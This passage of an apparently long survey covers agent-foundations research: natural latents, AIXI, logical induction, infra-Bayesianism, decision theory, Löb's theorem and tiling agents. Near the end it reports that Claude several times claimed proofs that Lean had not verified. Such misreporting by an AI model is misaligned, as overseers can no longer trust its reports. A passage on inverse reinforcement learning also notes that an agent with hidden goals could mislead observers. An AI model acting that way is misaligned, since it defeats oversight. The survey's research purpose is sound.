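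The condition about not remembering more than necessary is strong. If one robot also remembers the colour of the board, an observer can work out the second robot's memory from the first's, but not the reverse. The dictionary can also be arbitrarily complicated, so its existence doesn't mean anyone could find it. Experiments are needed to tell whether the internal states of real networks match in a simple way.

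Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for shared concepts in agents that make the same predictions, whatever their tasks. Their agents, Alice and Bob, agree about the probabilities of two observations, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden variable, or "latent", and the two latents may be quite different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent can be worked out from Bob's, whatever Bob's is. They prove that she can be sure exactly when hers, Λ, meets two conditions:

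- **Mediation:** once Λ is known, X<sub>1</sub> gives no further information about X<sub>2</sub>.
- **Redundancy:** either observation is enough to determine Λ.

They call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any large chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about a distant one.

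The conditions are sufficient because Bob's latent must account for everything the two observations have in common. That includes Alice's latent, since it can be read off from either observation. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use either X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub> as his latent, and Alice's latent can be worked out from each of them only if it is redundant.

Many useful concepts don't meet the conditions. Suppose a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, and Alice and Bob each explain the results with a latent, or hidden cause. The type of coin mediates between any two sets of tosses. If each set is a single toss, one toss identifies the type only 90% of the time, so the type isn't redundant and Bob's latent doesn't have to contain it. If each set has 1,000 tosses, either set makes the type practically certain, and any latent of Bob's that explains the connection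 between the sets must contain the type almost exactly. Wentworth and Lorell prove that their results tolerate small errors like the slight uncertainty that remains here. This matters because they expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate.

This bears on a problem in MIRI's 2014 agenda, where an agent's goal is to make diamond but its best model of the world has nothing labelled "atom". If "diamond" is a natural latent, the information is somewhere in the agent's model, provided the agent predicts the same observations as people do and divides them up in a compatible way. The theorem doesn't show whether diamond, let alone something like human welfare, meets the conditions, or how to find the concept inside a particular machine.

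### Can goals be recovered too?

For safety, an agent's goals matter at least as much as its knowledge, but none of these theorems recovers them. Richens and colleagues relate their procedure to planning, which finds a policy from a world model and a goal, and to inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure finds a world model from a policy and a set of goals, so the observer has to supply the goals.

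Inverse reinforcement learning can be used to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, but behaviour in one environment usually fits many goals. Suppose an observer knows the parcel robot's success rates and sees it recharge on low days and set off at once on high days. Its designers valued a late delivery at 90, but any value from 41 to 99 would produce the same policy. To narrow the range, the observer has to change the environment. If direct trips on a low battery succeeded 80% of the time, the robot would still recharge, because the expected value of recharging would be 88.2 and that of going directly would be 80. The observer could then conclude that the robot values a late delivery at 82 or more. Richens and colleagues note that determining a reward fully requires the optimal policy in several environments, just as their own procedure requires the agent's policy for several goals.

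The calculation also assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. A robot that never recharges may place little value on late deliveries, or it may value them at 90 and wrongly believe that trips on a low battery succeed 95% of the time. Richens and colleagues show that their procedure can recover an agent's beliefs, right or wrong, if the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. An observer could then use those beliefs to infer what the agent wants.

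But this works only if the agent tries to achieve whatever goals the observer sets. An agent with a goal of its own might choose its first move to serve that goal instead, and an observer who assumed it was pursuing the set goal would then be wrong about the agent's beliefs as well.

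## How can an agent learn about a world that contains it?

Theorems showing that a capable agent must have a world model don't explain how the agent could learn one. The best-known ideal of learning from scratch is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every program that could be producing what it sees, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. At step k it chooses

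a<sub>k</sub> = argmax<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>e<sub>m</sub></sub> (r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>) · Σ<sub>q: U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = e<sub>1</sub>…e<sub>m</sub></sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

Each e is a percept, meaning an observation together with a reward r. The formula is easier to read from right to left. U is a universal computer, which can run any program, and it runs the program q with the agent's actions as input. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, followed by one possible future. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>, so each extra bit halves the weight. The bracket holds the total reward from now until the final step, m. The sums in front of it average over what the agent might see, and each "max" stands for the assumption that the agent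 will take the best action at that step.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12, and one step remains. The shorter program has four times the weight.

| Program | Share of the weight | Reward for going left | Reward for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 12 bits | 20% | 0 | 5 |
| Expected reward | | 0.8 | 1.0 |

AIXI goes right, although it will probably earn nothing by doing so.

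No agent gets more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, weighted by their simplicity. Another agent can still do better in a particular environment, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out. The weights depend on U, which someone has to choose, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless considers the model essentially unique, arguing that it leaves no prior for anyone to choose. Nobody can run AIXI, because finding the programs that fit its observations requires determining which programs ever finish their output, which is the halting problem again.

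### The anvil

A robot that runs an approximation of AIXI might find an anvil hanging over its own computer. If it cuts the rope, the anvil will end its reasoning. But AIXI's formula includes a "max" over actions at every later step, so the robot plans as if it will still be choosing actions after the anvil lands. Experience can't correct this, because everything the robot has observed comes from a time when its computer was working. It may learn that anvils crush computers and still not connect the computer under the anvil with its own ability to choose. It will therefore cut the rope if doing so seems likely to bring a small reward.

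Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe the assumption that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI does have some way to represent an ending, because some programs stop producing output and its probabilities for the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. In *Value under ignorance in universal artificial intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability, as the chance of death or as ignorance.

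The choice of interpretation affects what the agent does. Suppose an action leads to a reward of 1 with probability 70% and −1 with probability 10%, and the remaining 20% of the probability is missing. If the missing part is treated as death, with a value of 0, the action is worth 0.6. If the agent treats it as ignorance and assumes the worst reward, −1, the action is worth 0.4. The robot can't learn from either interpretation that this anvil would destroy its computer.

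AIXI also has no hypothesis that includes itself, because its hypotheses are, roughly, things a computer can run, and no computer can run AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is outside its hypotheses for the same reason. Computable agents have a similar problem. One reason is that the world is too big for them to model. Another, which Matolcsi (2023) points out in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, is that an agent that could predict its own next action could adopt the policy of doing the opposite.

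### Putting the agent into its own hypotheses

The obvious fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study the simplest version, "joint AIXI", which treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and looks for programs that produce all of it. They consider an environment in which each percept copies the action before it. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge on this rule. Its hypotheses must predict the actions too, so a hypothesis with the right rule for percepts can lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

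Wyeth and Hutter also find a partial fix. If joint AIXI rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it eventually learns any deterministic environment. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments that involve chance. The failure may also be rarer than it sounds, because an adversary chooses the actions in the proof, and joint AIXI might never choose those actions itself.

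Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older approach from MIRI. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor gave AIXI's hypotheses access to a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 50%, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong, so the oracle tosses a fair coin to choose its answer. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and at that probability the rules allow either answer.

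With such an oracle, an agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself. An ordinary program can approximate the oracle by making a series of guesses at each answer. The guesses eventually settle on the right answer, though nobody can tell when they have settled.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. Self-AIXI optimises only its next action and predicts its later ones, instead of computing a long chain of "max" operations over them. People arguably plan like this, since we make plans without knowing whether we will stick to them. The 2023 paper assumed that the best policy was among those the agent thought it might be following. Reflective oracles supply beliefs for which that assumption is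 true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* applies self-prediction to agents that are learning about one another.

These agents still have unlimited time to think. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation, because it is unclear how such an agent would view improvements to its own reasoning.

### Betting on the digits of π

An agent with limited time also faces logical uncertainty, one of the problems on MIRI's 2014 agenda. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Someone who hasn't calculated it should presumably think there is about a 10% chance that it's a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this. If the digit is a 7, that is a logical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner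 has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Each day the reasoner posts its prices, traders buy and sell at them, and a slow process of deduction proves a few more theorems. A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit it. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

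Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. Once deduction has proved the statement, each purchase makes an immediate profit of 50 cents. The trader's gains grow without limit, while its losses could never have exceeded the cost of the shares it bought before the proof.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever settle. If "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 together. Now suppose the price of "this digit is a 7" stays at 20 cents for digits of π too distant for anyone to compute in time. A trader who sells one share for each such digit will pay out only about 10 cents a share on average. If the digits are hard to predict, the price has to settle near 10 cents.

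This is a weaker version of the betting argument for consistent beliefs, which rules out a sure loss to any trader, however much computing it needs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy it. Their program simulates more and more traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one trader. It then finds prices at which the combined trader can make at most 2<sup>−n</sup> dollars on day n, so its total gain stays below a dollar.

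Such prices exist because the rules require traders to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. Without that rule, there might be no such price for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, because traders would buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other. A trader who changes smoothly from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between, and the reasoner can post that price.

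Many other good properties follow from the criterion. If an efficient program can list a series of theorems, the reasoner learns to give them high probabilities, often long before deduction proves them. It knows roughly what its own current probabilities are, and it trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. In the limit, its beliefs are consistent.

Convergence can be extremely slow, though. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula can give, for every provable statement and every price below $1, a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. People could use such a formula to decide whether any given statement is provable. A reasoner also satisfies the criterion even if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about this year's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately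 impractical". It also only forms beliefs, and doesn't decide what to do or what to think about next.

### Hypotheses that leave something out

More time to think would not help an agent whose world is too complex to be among its hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes that a learner can't even treat every environment as possible, so the true one may be missing from the start. In Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can describe just part of the world. It is a set of probability distributions, H, that agree about that part and may differ about everything else. The agent chooses the action a that does best in the worst case:

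max<sub>a</sub> min<sub>μ ∈ H</sub> E<sub>μ</sub>[U | a]

Here μ is a distribution in the set, and E<sub>μ</sub> is the expected utility under μ. Suppose the parcel robot can use a lift or a slow ramp. The ramp has an 80% chance of a late delivery, worth 90, so its expected value is 72. The lift has between a 60% and 95% chance of a prompt delivery, worth 100, depending on a repair crew whose habits the robot can't model. The lift's worst-case expected value is 60, so the robot takes the ramp. If it learns that the lift works at least 75% of the time, that worst case rises to 75 and the robot switches to the lift.

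The robot is less pessimistic than the formula suggests. It gives each of many such hypotheses a prior probability, learns which ones fit, and assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves open.

One of Matolcsi's examples shows why ordinary learning theory needs something like this. An agent has two buttons, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing, and a light shows 0 or 1 after each press. In all of the agent's hypotheses, the world is a slot machine, meaning that the light depends only on the latest press and on luck. Suppose the agent's policy is to press the worthless button as long as the light alternates, then switch permanently to the other button. On any slot machine the alternation soon breaks, so the policy wastes only about two presses on average and counts as a good learner. But if someone has wired the light to alternate, the agent keeps pressing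 the worthless button and never gets a reward.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that leaves the light's behaviour completely open. The alternating light is then one of the cases its policy has to handle, and a policy with low regret for that hypothesis can't have this flaw.

Replacing the odd policy with the best one for a given prior does not solve the problem. In another of Matolcsi's examples, the agent's observations spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long reward if the agent keeps choosing the worse action for a while. The reward never comes, and a new message contains an apology and another promise. Under some priors, the ideal Bayesian agent keeps believing these messages for a substantial part of its life.

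### Matolcsi's review and the replies

Matolcsi spent about three months studying infra-Bayesianism in a programme with Kosoy as mentor, and concluded that its general guarantees were still "pretty weak", though the theory might be getting closer to the problem. Traps are one gap. Suppose the left door leads to permanent happiness and the right door to permanent misery in one possible world, and the doors are swapped in another. No policy has low regret in both worlds. Matolcsi says that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do in this case, although infra-Bayesianism was never meant to solve this. AIXI Labs studies AIXI partly because textbook reinforcement learning assumes there are no traps.

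In a companion review from the same day, Matolcsi found surprisingly few results for so much mathematics, though basically only two people had worked on it for a few years. Matolcsi advises newcomers to try the problems in their own way before learning the framework, and also questions whether ideal agents are the right thing to study. Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind, Matolcsi argues, but a better theory of ideal reasoning would not have helped British generals predict his movements. Matolcsi expects the first very dangerous AI systems to be about as far from ideal as Napoleon was.

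In the discussion that followed, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet, and said that some algorithms already met it for natural classes of hypotheses. Kosoy also defended the framework's treatment of games in which others predict the agent's choice, by saying that it applies to agents that have to learn the game. This answers the charge of too few results better than the point about Napoleon, which depends on what real AI systems turn out to be like.

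Another dispute concerns infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of infra-Bayesianism in which the agent asks which computations the universe is running, including its own. Under its "monotonicity principle", an agent can never consider an additional computation bad in itself, so it couldn't wish that a painful experience had never happened. Matolcsi argued that infra-Bayesianism leads naturally to this principle, and one commenter called it a fatal problem. The principle may be avoidable, since Marcus Ogren published a non-monotonic version in 2025, which is listed in LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of posts on the subject.

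Since the review, Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, has studied slot machines whose odds the player knows only as a set of possible distributions. In many cases the total regret over N rounds grows roughly in proportion to √N, so playing a hundred times as long cuts the average regret per round to about a tenth. Kosoy left open when a computer can efficiently run an algorithm that achieves this, and how to extend the results to reinforcement learning, where actions have lasting effects.

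Appel and Kosoy studied the extension in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025). In their setting, the environment can pick a new distribution from the set in every round, based on everything that has happened so far. They derive regret bounds that also cover reinforcement learning with a finite number of states, but they don't address computing time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) covers that subject.

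Kosoy's *Ambiguous online learning* (2026) applies the same idea to prediction. Hypotheses and predictions may both allow several outcomes, and a prediction is correct if it includes the right outcome and none that the true hypothesis forbids. Kosoy proves that, for every class of hypotheses, the best learner's mistakes over N rounds either stay below a fixed number, grow roughly as √N, or grow in proportion to N. In the last case, no useful learning is possible.

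Simulated agents also provide some evidence. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents did better than classical ones in the worst case. Infra-Bayesian agents optimise for the worst case, so this result supports the method more than the claim that real agents need it.

Researchers disagree about how much efficiency to demand of algorithms. AIXI Labs would prefer efficient algorithms with proven guarantees if they existed for sufficiently general environments, but considers it too restrictive to require them. Modern AI systems succeed by using learned shortcuts on problems that are intractable in the worst case, and the lab thinks these systems already resemble AIXI more than they resemble textbook methods. That is a good reason to study AIXI as a description of powerful systems, but it doesn't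 help someone who wants a guarantee about a program they can run.

### Storing what the agent learns

An agent that is small compared with its world can't search everything it knows before each decision, so it matters how it organises its knowledge. Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation", published in 2025, is about this problem. Ordinary compression makes a record as short as possible, but answering a single question may require unpacking all of it. In *condensation and relevance*, Abram Demski explains that condensation also saves space, but sorts the information into pieces so that a typical question requires only a few.

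Suppose the parcel robot keeps its notes on cards. A power cut on the third floor affects both the lift and a charger, so the robot should record it on a card that it reads for questions about either. It should record a faulty lift door on a separate card that it reads only for questions about the lift. If both facts were on one card, the robot would have to read about the door whenever it needed to recharge. Recording the power cut on two cards would waste space.

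Eisenstat's main result, as *elementary condensation* summarises it, is that any two agents that divide up the same data well enough will agree on the concepts. Demski's review, *Condensation*, compares the theory to Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents. Eisenstat adds a reason that suits embedded agents, which is that the effort of looking things up pushes them towards shared concepts. But the result is about agents with the same data, and agents in different parts of a large world will usually have seen different things.

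## How should an agent decide when others can predict it, and when can it trust a successor?

Others can study an agent that is part of their world. They may know its habits or have read its program, and can act on what they expect it to do. Decision theorists usually approach this situation through Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969.

### Two boxes

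An agent faces a transparent box that contains $1,000 and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

Evidential decision theory recommends whichever action would be the best news. It treats the agent's choice as evidence about the prediction:

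Opaque box only: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. If the box is full with probability q, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. Yet agents who take one box usually leave with $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for agents who reason this way.

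Another puzzle makes the evidential theory look worse. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though refusing does nothing to prevent cancer.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes an agent that takes one box and also smokes. The paper compares the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are working, they show the same answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other. The agent's decision is likewise the output of a function, and the predictor's model of the agent computes nearly the same function. A functional agent therefore asks which output of the function would be best. It compares taking one box when the predictor expected one with taking both when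 the predictor expected both, and it takes one. A lesion doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, so the agent smokes.

The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A causal agent defects because its choice can't affect the copy's, while a functional agent cooperates because the copy will make the same choice.

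### Objections to functional decision theory

The standard defence of taking both boxes is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares, who trace this defence to the philosopher James Joyce, agree that some problems would be unfair, such as one that paid agents for choosing alphabetically. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes an agent will take, not how it decides. They add that a causal agent, given the chance before the prediction, would commit itself to taking one box. It would never commit itself to not smoking, so even the causal theory treats the two puzzles differently.

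In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill raised a different objection. Suppose an agent must take one of two open boxes and sees a bomb in the left one. Taking the left box means death, and taking the right one costs $100. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box, because an agent with that policy almost never finds a bomb in it and saves $100. The policy is a good one unless the agent values its life at more than 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. But this agent can see that it is in one of the rare cases with a bomb, where following the policy means dying to save $100. A defender has to judge the policy by all the cases it covers, including those the agent knows it isn't in.

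In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) asks how anyone could build Newcomb's predictor. Evidential decision theory favours one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, so statistical patterns in people's ages and school grades might be enough. Neal thinks taking both boxes is clearly rational in such cases. He argues that near-perfect prediction, however, would require simulating the participant's thoughts, and then nobody making the choice could tell whether they were the participant or the simulation. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the simulated person cares what the real one gets. Taking one box then gains $500,000 on average, because the simulation's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. Giving up the other box loses only $500 on average, so even causal decision theory recommends taking one box.

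Neal and the functional theorists may disagree less than it seems. A predictor who relies on ages and grades is more like the lesion than like a calculator, so a functional agent presumably has no reason to leave the $1,000 either. The hard cases are those in which a predictor knows someone well but doesn't reproduce their reasoning. *Functional Decision Theory* gives no precise test for these cases, and *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) says the theory's biggest open problem is the lack of a method for detecting, from raw data, whether a prediction depends on the agent's reasoning.

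Part of the dispute is about whether we are evaluating a choice or the program that makes it. Someone already standing in front of the boxes has a strong argument for taking both, but anyone writing a program that others will read before they deal with it should write one that takes a single box, and a causal decision theorist would agree. Designers of agents are usually in the second situation.

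### Taking 5 instead of 10

All these theories compare what would happen if the agent took each of its options. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out which option it will take, and the others are then impossible. Evidential decision theory can't evaluate an action the agent is certain not to take, because the calculation divides by a probability of zero. In ordinary logic, an if-then statement with a false condition is true, so if the agent never takes an option, "if I take it, I get a fortune" and "if I take it, I get nothing" are both true.

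The five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency*, shows how this can go wrong. An agent can take $5 or $10, and it gets whatever it takes. Its program searches for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x is larger than y. If it finds one within a generous time limit, it takes 5. Otherwise it takes 10. Let S be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

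1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S.
2. It then takes 5, because 5 is more than 0.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It doesn't take 10, so the second half is true as well.

So if S has a proof that the agent can find, S is true. The agent can carry out this argument in its proof system, so by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it can prove S. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes $5. Its logic contains no error, because S is true of an agent that never takes $10.

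One patch is to make the agent take any action that it proves it won't take. If the agent looks for such proofs first and for long enough, a consistent system can't prove that the agent will leave the 10, so the argument for S fails. The patch works in this example, but doesn't explain what it means to say the agent "would" have got 10.

### Löb's theorem and cooperation by proof

Löb's theorem applies to any proof system that is strong enough to reason about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if there is a proof of x, then x is true", it can prove x itself. With □x for "there is a proof of x" and ⊢ for "the system proves",

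if ⊢ □x → x, then ⊢ x

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then x". Suppose L is provable. The system then proves "if L is provable, then x". It can also prove that L is provable, so it proves x, and x is then true by the theorem's premise. So if L is provable, then x, which is equivalent to L. This argument proves L, so L is provable and x follows.

The theorem therefore limits what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. It can prove "if x is provable, then x is true" only when it can already prove x. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that when x is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

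In the five-and-ten problem, the conclusion of a proof becomes true because the agent finds the proof, and the agent does worse as a result. The same mechanism can help two programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once after reading each other's code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that if the programs used the simpler rule of cooperating only with exact copies of themselves, adding a comment to one program's code would be enough to make the other defect.

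*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, FairBot, that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem likely to wait for each other forever. Let x be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose there is a proof of x.
2. Then there is a proof that the second FairBot cooperates, so the first finds it and cooperates.
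3. For the same reason, the second cooperates.
4. So x is true. The proof system can check this reasoning, which means that it proves □x → x.
5. By Löb's theorem, it proves x. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

If the proof system is sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when its opponent does. It cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, even if they use a different proof system. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it would do better by defecting. PrudentBot is more selective. It also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against the program that always cooperates.

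These programs search through infinitely many possible proofs. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, so FairBots with a large enough limit also cooperate. The result doesn't depend on how the agents are built, but it requires that each can read the other's program and reason about it.

### Payor's lemma

A less famous result, Payor's lemma, also produces cooperation:

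if ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then ⊢ x

Its proof needs no sentence that refers to itself.

1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whether or not it has a proof.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because the system can turn any proof of x into a proof of the right-hand side of step 1.
3. □x → x, from step 2 and the premise.
4. □(□x → x), because the system has just proved step 3.
5. x, from step 4 and the premise.

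Critch suggested a strategy that matches the lemma, in which a player cooperates if it finds a proof that if everyone believed that everyone would cooperate, then everyone would. If all the players follow this strategy, the lemma's premise holds and they all cooperate.

Demski, in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025), prefers Payor's lemma because Löb's theorem works badly under uncertainty. If "belief" means a high probability instead of a proof, trusting a belief no longer guarantees having it. For example, someone can be confident that their estimate of the chance of rain is accurate and still think rain unlikely. Löbian cooperation can also break down if the players' proof systems differ slightly in strength. Payor's lemma looks easier to adapt. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* conjectures that some version of it holds for many theories of self-referential probability, but calls its own theorem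 very limited evidence for this. Demski has not found a general decision procedure based on the lemma.

### Approving a successor

Vingean reflection, a problem in the 2014 agenda, is how an agent can trust a successor whose choices it can't check in advance. Löb's theorem makes this hard for agents that act only on proofs. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is one design for such an agent. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes it as rewriting its own code once an internal search finds a proof in favour of the change.

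*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a toy version of "tiling", the preservation of an agent's properties across successors. A program is offered either chocolate or a successor, whose code it sees, and decides whether to accept. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate, which stands for whatever behaviour the designer needs to preserve.

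A program is "good" if it accepts chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors that starts with it. The obvious design accepts chocolate, and accepts a successor if it finds a proof that the successor is good. If the proof system is sound, this program is good, but it can't accept an exact copy of itself. To prove the copy good, the system would have to prove, for every program Y, that if it can prove Y is good, then Y is good. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about Y also proves that Y is good. It would therefore prove that even a program that refuses chocolate is good, which a sound system can't do.

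The agent therefore can't approve a successor on the grounds that the successor acts only on proofs and the proof system is sound. If the agent used a stronger system than its successor, it could prove the successor's system sound, but each generation would then have to reason in a weaker system than the one before.

Payor's solution changes what the agent has to prove. A program is good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts can be proved good in the same sense. The program accepts only successors that come with such a proof, so it can easily prove that it is good, and it therefore accepts its copy. It never has to prove in advance that all its future proofs will be correct. An outsider who trusts the proof system can still conclude that every program in the chain accepts chocolate.

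The new program also accepts every successor that the original accepted. But it rejects a program that requires only a proof that a proof of goodness exists, though such a program seems harmless. Payor calls the change "quite problem-specific" and credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier. An older rule, which *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* attributes to a correspondent named Wei, accepts a successor if there is a proof that the successor accepts chocolate and rejects every program that the present program would reject. A program can accept its copy under this rule. But its successors can never become better at recognising good programs, which is a serious restriction if they are supposed to be smarter.

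Other researchers restrict the environment or the logic. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, shows that certain proof-based agents can build successors like themselves in worlds with a specific causal structure. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) reports that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposes two that don't. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with approximate trust over a limited period.

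### Successors that would choose differently

An agent may also distrust a successor whose reasoning is sound. An agent that uses causal decision theory and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week has a reason to rewrite itself today, because its later self would take both boxes. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) therefore treats tiling as a test of decision theories, which a theory fails if it recommends its own replacement.

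In "counterfactual mugging", a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so causal and evidential agents refuse. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, the agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin landed, so it pays without needing to bind itself in advance.

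The theory has two versions. Suppose an agent presses a red or green button, forgets its choice, and then learns that it is choosing for the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using the first version chooses one action at a time. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is $4 and of green $2, so it may press red both times. An agent using the later version chooses its whole policy at once and presses green both times.

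Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its response to everything in advance never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided its results depend only on how it behaves. The proof is easy, because the agent can adopt from the start any behaviour that a modification would produce. They find this unsatisfying, since such an agent doesn't have to trust a later self.

Their theorem for the first version is closer to the original problem. The agent knows the rule its later self will use, but not what the rule will recommend. But the theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, the agent's choices must not conflict as the two button presses do, and the agent must be able to judge how good its best later action will be without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this last ability to knowing how good your next chess move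 will be before you have found it. The proof also assumes the agent can reason about its own probabilities, an ability they hope to model with something like logical induction.

*What comes with cheap math* (2026) describes an attempt to model people and AI systems as logical inductors and ask when the people can justifiably trust the AI. The researchers had Claude produce most of the mathematics and check it in the proof checker Lean. Several times they found a large gap between what Claude claimed to have proved and what Lean had verified. A proof checker also can't establish whether a model of trust resembles real trust, and the researchers acknowledge that their model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

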